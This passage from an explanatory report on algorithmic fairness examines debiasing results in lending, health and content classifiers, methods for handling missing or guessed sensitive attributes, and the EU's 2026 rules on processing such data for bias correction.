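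Better data would also help where hospital records differ from what happened to the patient, a problem that no penalty can fix. If someone is discharged from Stanford and readmitted to a different hospital, Stanford's records may show no readmission. If this is more common in one group, even a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly will underestimate that group's risk. The records also can't show whether a prediction would improve anyone's health, because that depends on what doctors do with it. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by the effects of the care it leads to, and accept that sometimes the right decision is not to use one.

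### Twenty thousand loan applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. The lender had not recorded ethnicity, so Alcarva inferred a disadvantaged group from postcodes and surnames. The table gives each model's AUC and the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by that of the other applicants. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

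| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression on reweighted data | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Gradient boosting with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The last two rows describe different kinds of model, so the rise in the ratio from 0.58 to 0.84 and the 2.7-point drop in AUC may not be due only to the adversary. Isolating its effect would require a comparison with plain gradient boosting. It is also unclear how the adversary worked, since boosted trees have no learned representation to use as its input. The only correction to the neural network was an adjustment to its borderline decisions after training, which raised its ratio to 0.81.

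The reweighting result is a proper comparison of one model with and without debiasing. Reweighting gives more influence to combinations of group and outcome that are too rare in the data. It raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points, so the lender could reach about the same ratio with a much simpler method than the adversary.

Some of the published figures don't fit together, however. For the plain logistic regression, Alcarva gives an approval gap of 5.7 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67. Both can be true only if the lender approves about 17% of one group and 12% of the other. But about 85% of borrowers repaid, so a model that approved so few people could be right about a third of the time at most, and the stated accuracy is 78.5%. The predicted probabilities also look poor. Their average squared error is 0.162, whereas giving everyone a 15.2% chance of default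 would produce an error of

0.152 × 0.848 ≈ 0.129

These problems make the exact costs of debiasing unreliable.

Even with consistent figures, one lender's data could support only limited conclusions. The data can show that a model approves two inferred groups at different rates, and how reweighting changes those rates. Because only borrowers can repay or default, the data can't show how well the model would judge people the lender turned away. If the lender had rejected many good applicants from one group, it could find out only by lending to some applicants it would normally reject.

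A low approval ratio does not prove discrimination, since even the perfect loan model has a ratio of 0.50. ACPR (2026), a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, distinguishes disparity from discrimination, and finding discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context. Another lender would have different applicants and past decisions, so debiasing might reduce performance by a different amount.

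### A production classifier at Google

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed first-hand account of these methods in a product. It describes a Google team's work on a classifier that detects items breaking a product's policy, so that the company can act against them. A false positive harms a user who has done nothing wrong. Only a few users had shared their demographic details. The team could use these details for training and testing, but could not set a separate cut-off for each group because it did not know which group most users belonged to.

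At first, the false-positive rate for one group (Group 1 in the paper) was 5.3 times that for everyone else. Part of the difference arose because more of this group's items were borderline, even to human raters. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 10% of borderline items and 1% of clear ones, whoever posted them. If half of Group 1's acceptable items are borderline but only a tenth of other people's are, the overall rates are 5.5% and 1.9%, a ratio of 2.9. Beutel and colleagues therefore proposed comparing items with similar human ratings and averaging the differences.

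They then changed the model in steps. The table gives the ratio of false-positive rates between Group 1 and everyone else, averaged over ten training runs. The starting ratio is lower than 5.3, apparently because of the adjustment for human ratings.

| Model | Ratio of false-positive rates |
|---|---|
| Original linear model | 2.62 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.44 |
| Neural network with an adversary | 1.04 |
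| Neural network with a correlation penalty | 1.05 |

A more flexible model alone removed almost three quarters of the ratio's excess over 1, the value that represents equality. The adversary removed most of the rest and also lowered Group 1's false-positive rate, so the improvement did not come from treating other people worse. But the adversary's training was sometimes unstable, and the team preferred to penalize the absolute correlation between score and group among acceptable items. The penalty produced nearly the same ratio without a second network to train.

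Results for a second group were less encouraging. The neural network reduced the group's ratio from 1.76 to 1.25 but raised false-positive rates for this group and for everyone else. Applying penalties for both groups together brought the ratio to 1.11 but again didn't lower the second group's false-positive rate. The team withheld all absolute error rates as sensitive, so readers can't tell how many people the changes affected. The team also didn't report whether Google launched the new version.

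Google has since offered developers a related penalty, MinDiff. Veldanda and colleagues tested it on public photographs, so their results don't show what MinDiff achieves in a product.

Beutel and colleagues remarked in 2019 that companies had published far less about fairness in their products than researchers had published about methods. Interviews suggest that many teams may have little to report. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267 for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018). They found a mismatch between the problems product teams faced and the solutions researchers offered. Only two or three of the 26 practitioners in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) described using explicit fairness measures such as equalized odds. Many did little or no fairness testing,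 and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy.

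## When the attribute is unrecorded or unknown

Few product teams test for unequal error rates, and many can't because, like the Google team and Alcarva's lender, they have no full record of the attribute. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, cite the interviews by Holstein and colleagues, among other studies, as evidence that privacy rules often keep such data from developers. They add that Meta estimated people's race from ZIP codes and census data, and that Twitter did something similar.

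The law can also require a fairness check while restricting the data for it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of US credit card and car loan companies, which had to show that they did not discriminate by race. They could ask applicants their race only for compliance checks, and applicants could decline to answer.

What a developer can do depends on how much they know about the attribute:

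| What the developer has | Adversarial training | Disentanglement | Constraints and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label for everyone | Any version | Any version | Any version |
| Labels for a few people | The adversary trains on those people | The attribute's part of the representation trains on those people | The program estimates the gap from those people |
| A guess for everyone | The adversary predicts the guess | The attribute's part encodes the guess | The limit applies to the guessed groups |
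| Nothing | The adversary has nothing to predict | Methods that infer the bias from easy examples | No groups to compare, but training can limit the loss on the worst cases |

*A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) also covers attributes that exist but must stay private. For instance, a trusted third party may hold them, or the developer may receive them only with random noise added.

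### A few hundred labels

An adversary does not need to know the sensitive attribute for every training example. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, trained a small network on the Adult data and gave its gradient-reversal adversary the sex of 500 to 4,000 people. In most cases, even 500 labels (1.5% of the training data) significantly narrowed the gaps between men and women.

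The choice of people in the adversary's sample mattered as well as their number. A sample with equal numbers of men and women narrowed the gaps much more than a random sample did, and results varied less between runs, but accuracy fell further. A sample of only high earners did most to equalise true-positive rates, while a sample of only low earners did most to equalise true-negative rates.

Beutel and colleagues argue that training the adversary on a sample with both high and low earners leads to demographic parity. That is true only if the sample keeps each group's base rate. Suppose a lender trains its adversary on equal numbers of good borrowers and defaulters from each group. A loan model that predicts repayment perfectly approves half of each group in this sample, so the adversary can't tell the groups apart from the model's decisions, even though the approval gap among real applicants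 is 0.30.

A balanced sample can also cost more than its size suggests. If a group makes up 5% of users, finding 250 of its members takes about 5,000 randomly chosen people. And a sample that is large enough for training may be too small for testing. With 250 people from each group and an approval rate of 50%, the standard error of the measured gap is

√( 0.5 × 0.5 × (1/250 + 1/250) ) ≈ 0.045

so the developer could not tell a gap of 5 points from no gap.

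*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) uses the few labels to train a detector instead of an adversary. The detector reads one layer of an already trained network and estimates how likely an example is to belong to the minority group. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the network switches on a small adjustment to its weights. This adjustment is trained to move a minority example's representation towards the average for majority examples with the same label, and away from the averages for other labels. The method therefore aims for something like class-conditional invariance, but changes only the representations of examples that the detector flags.

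Overall accuracy does not fall as long as

TPR / FPR ≥ ( (1 − p) / p ) × ( c / b )

Here TPR is the share of minority examples that the detector flags, FPR is the share of majority examples it flags by mistake, and p is the minority's share of the data. The adjustment would raise accuracy by b if applied to the whole minority, and lower it by c if applied to the whole majority. If p is 0.15, b is 10 points and c is 2 points, the required ratio of TPR to FPR is only 1.13.

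The main test, on CelebA, was to recognise whether a face was male. The bias attribute was blond hair, which is rarer among men. The table shows the results as Zhou and colleagues labelled the hair colour of more training images.

| Images with a hair label | Detector's TPR / FPR | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 77.7 | 10.2 |
| 163 | 10.9 | 81.9 | 7.3 |
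| 813 | 11.2 | 83.5 | 7.0 |
| 1,627 | 11.1 | 84.7 | 6.5 |
| 16,269 | 13.3 | 85.5 | 6.4 |
| 162,688 | 23.7 | 86.0 | 5.9 |

The first 163 labels produced half of the total improvement in worst-group accuracy, and 1,627 labels produced more than four fifths. Overall accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 95.9%.

The published definition of the worst group doesn't fit these results. Under that definition, the two groups are all blond people, who make up about 15% of the images, and everyone else. In another test, the network used everyone's true hair colour, and worst-group accuracy rose by 10.3 points. A gain that large for all blond people would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.5 points, but overall accuracy rose by 0.1. The worst group is therefore probably blond men, who would be about 1% of the images. The result is still useful, but it applies to far fewer people than the definition implies.

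The method also tolerated bad labels. When Zhou and colleagues randomised 40% of the hair labels, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.2% to 85.0%. FairSplit's benefit, by contrast, disappeared when 30% of the labels were wrong. Hair colour is a harmless attribute, but with race or sex, the network would be guessing each person's group and treating the groups differently, which Lohaus and colleagues warn may be unlawful.

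### What errors in a guessed attribute do

A developer with no labels for the attribute can guess it from a proxy such as a surname or address. Wrong guesses can make the measured gap too large or too small.

Chen and colleagues show how the estimated gap in approval rates can be too large when group membership is guessed. In one example, two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each. Group A makes up 70 of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one, and the rest belong to group B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who assigns all applicants to their neighbourhood's larger group would find rates of 100% for A and 0% for B.

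In a second example, the lender favours group B in both neighbourhoods, approving 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich one, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The table compares the true gaps with two estimates. The weighted estimate, which Chen and colleagues propose, counts each applicant in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B.

| Lending rule | True gap (points) | Gap from guessed groups | Weighted estimate |
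|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only the rich neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favour group B within each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |

The weighted estimate is exact when approval depends only on the neighbourhood. On real mortgage applications, with location as the proxy for race, assigning applicants to guessed groups generally exaggerated the gap, and the size of the error depended strongly on how confident a guess had to be. The weighted estimate tended to be too low. Such errors can have serious consequences. A US regulator used guesses from surnames and addresses to support a $98 million fine against a car lender.

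Zhu and colleagues found the opposite error on Compas. When they guessed defendants' race from their last names, some models had a measured gap of 0.02 but a true gap above 0.10. The guesses also reversed the fairness ranking of two kinds of model, so a developer who relied on them would have chosen the less fair kind.

The two results differ because of who gets misclassified. Suppose that within each true group, a wrong guess is unrelated to the model's decision. Then

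measured gap = true gap × (1 − e_A − e_B)

where e_A is the share of people guessed to be in A who are really in B, and e_B is the reverse. If both are 20%, the original loan model's approval gap of 0.285 shrinks to 0.171. In the first neighbourhood example, the formula would turn 40 points into 16, but the auditor measured 100. There, the members of B whom the auditor mistook for A were exactly the ones who got loans.

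Anyone who knows the error rates can reverse this shrinkage, and Zhu and colleagues showed how to estimate them from three proxies without any true labels. In a simple case, the groups are equally large and each proxy is right equally often in both. If two proxies have accuracies q₁ and q₂ and make independent mistakes, they agree on a share of people equal to

½ [ 1 + (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1) ]

Suppose the first proxy agrees with each of the others on 62% of people, and those two agree with each other on 58%. The three equations have only one solution in which the proxies do better than guessing, with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%. The proxies can therefore be quite weak, and weaker proxies reveal less about each person. In tests on Compas and CelebA, the corrected gaps were much more accurate than the uncorrected ones. But the calculation assumes that the proxies make mistakes independently.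 Three proxies that all use a person's address will tend to be wrong about the same people, so the calculation will overestimate their accuracy.

Training on guesses can also leave gaps that the developer doesn't see. Suppose the lender in the second example adjusts approvals until every neighbourhood has a 50% approval rate, but still favours group B by 10 points within each one. The guessed groups then have equal approval rates, while the true rates are 45.8% for group A and 54.2% for group B.

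In practice the results are often better than this. According to Kenfack and colleagues, constraints on guessed groups can improve fairness between the true groups if the labelled people used to train the guessing model resemble everyone else, though true labels work better. Poor proxies can worsen both accuracy and fairness. One remedy applies the constraint mainly to people whose group the model can guess with confidence, and another assigns random groups to people whose group it can't guess confidently. FairRF works without guessing groups, by penalising correlation between predictions and features related to the attribute, such as marital status when the attribute is sex.

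### Do label-free methods really need no labels?

If nobody knows which attribute causes the bias, its values can't be guessed. Most methods for this case instead give more weight to examples that a model gets wrong. Learning from Failure, for instance, does this with a biased network and a debiased one.

Kenfack and colleagues warn that the misclassified examples may not come from the group that is truly disadvantaged, and that focusing on them can make a model highly sensitive to outliers. A wrong label shows the problem. Take a red image of a 0 that somebody recorded as a 1, in a dataset where most zeros are red. The biased network might give the recorded label a probability of 0.01, and the debiased network 0.05. Learning from Failure would then give the example a weight of

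4.61 / (4.61 + 3.00) = 0.61

compared with 0.02 for the correctly labelled red 0 in the earlier example. The method can't distinguish an informative exception from a mistake.

Tuning is also harder without attribute labels. Developers usually choose settings such as the number of training steps by accuracy on validation data. If 99% of the validation examples follow the bias, a model that is right on all of those and on 20% of the exceptions will score 99.2%. A model that is right on 95% of both will score only 95%, so the developer would reject it, although it is far better where the bias is absent. To prefer the second model, the developer has to know which examples are the exceptions, and that requires attribute labels.

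Some methods that train without attribute labels still use them for tuning. Zhou and colleagues note that Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to difficult examples, relies on a small labelled validation set. The version of their own method for unlabelled data treats examples with unusual representations as likely members of the minority. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 77.9% to 82.3%. They say this version uses no attribute labels for training or validation, but they also describe choosing the threshold for detecting unusual representations to balance true-positive and false-positive rates. Calculating those rates requires labels, and they don't explain how the unlabelled version avoided this.

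The threshold considerably affects worst-group accuracy. In a test of the labelled version, a threshold of 0.5 gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.2% and an overall accuracy of 95.9%, while a threshold of 0.8 gave 82.1% and 96.0%. A developer who could see only overall accuracy would choose 0.8 and lose half of the improvement in worst-group accuracy over plain training.

Even if its result is taken at face value, the unlabelled version did no better than the labelled version did with hair labels for 813 images, and about as well as it did with 163. The two other label-free methods in the comparison reached 81.4% and 82.0%, while Group DRO, with full labels, reached 87.4%. Searching for unusual examples also suits this bias, because blond people are a minority. It would help little in finding a bias between men and women in data with equal numbers of each.

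The task is harder when the data contain several biases. When Shrestha and colleagues planted seven biases in their images, Learning from Failure did better than plain training but still misclassified more than four in ten test images. Correcting one bias may also make a network rely more on another. If colour and background each match the label in 90% of images, a developer can reweight the data until colour no longer predicts the label, but background may still be a reliable shortcut.

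Known attributes need separate corrections too. Zhou and colleagues tested this on hate speech, using the race and gender of the people that posts were about. On one language model, correcting for race cut the equalized-odds gap for race from 20.1 points to 11.2 but hardly changed the gap for gender, which went from 12.9 to 12.6. Adding a correction for gender reduced that gap to 8.2. On a smaller model, the gender correction narrowed the equalized-odds gap but widened the gap in positive predictions from 7.6 points to 12.9.

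### Why the data can't identify the bias

Better algorithms can't fully solve this problem, because the same training data may be consistent with different biases. Suppose a lender records two yes-or-no features, u and v. Each matches the repayment label for 90% of past applicants, and their errors are independent. At a new branch, one feature will still match for 90% of applicants, but the other will match for only 50%, no better than chance.

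The records don't show which feature will fail, because the data would look the same if the names of u and v were swapped. The table gives the accuracy of three possible rules.

| Rule | Past applicants | New branch, if v fails | New branch, if u fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow u | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Follow v | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Follow both, and toss a coin when they disagree | 90% | 70% | 70% |

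All three rules fit the past data equally well, so a method can choose the right one only by adding an assumption. Learning from Failure assumes that the bias is the easier feature to learn. That was correct for coloured digits, but it could be wrong for a scan in which a large tumour is obvious and the patient's sex is hard to see. The method might then treat the tumour as the bias.

Outside information can show which feature is less stable. If v matches for only 70% of applicants at a second branch while u still matches for 90%, v is evidently the less stable one. But the law may forbid a lender to use even a stable feature, such as sex, which might predict repayment equally well at every branch. Somebody has to decide that sex is the bias attribute, and checking whether a model relies on it usually requires data on people's sex.

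### What EU law allows

Collecting such data can be unlawful. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 4a* lists these categories as a person's race or ethnicity, political views, religion or philosophy, union membership, health, genes, sex life, sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer can record them under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

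Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems process the listed categories of data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

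Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. For the organisations it adds, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The article permits these organisations to look for bias but doesn't oblige them to. Everyone who relies on it must meet six conditions:

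- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and strong security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation protect them.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
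- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

"Strictly necessary" is a demanding standard, and it was disputed during the negotiations. SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, put it back into the text.

These conditions seem to suit debiasing methods that use the attribute only in training, since the data can be deleted afterwards. Separate cut-offs are hard to reconcile with deletion because they require each applicant's group for every decision. Deletion may also make it difficult to recheck a model when its applicants change, and the ban on sharing could keep the data from outside auditors. Guessing ethnicity from surnames may not avoid the rules, since the guesses could also count as sensitive data.

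In the preamble, the European Union describes bias correction as a substantial public interest, which is one of the grounds for an exception under GDPR Article 9. It also says developers should be able to use the data while preparing for the rules on high-risk systems. The permission takes effect well before those rules, which apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

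A separate reform of the GDPR is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. One part of the Commission's proposal, described in a discussion paper from the Council of the EU, would excuse developers whose AI data contain sensitive information they did not set out to process. A lender that deliberately records ethnicity to test for bias would still have to rely on Article 4a or another exception.
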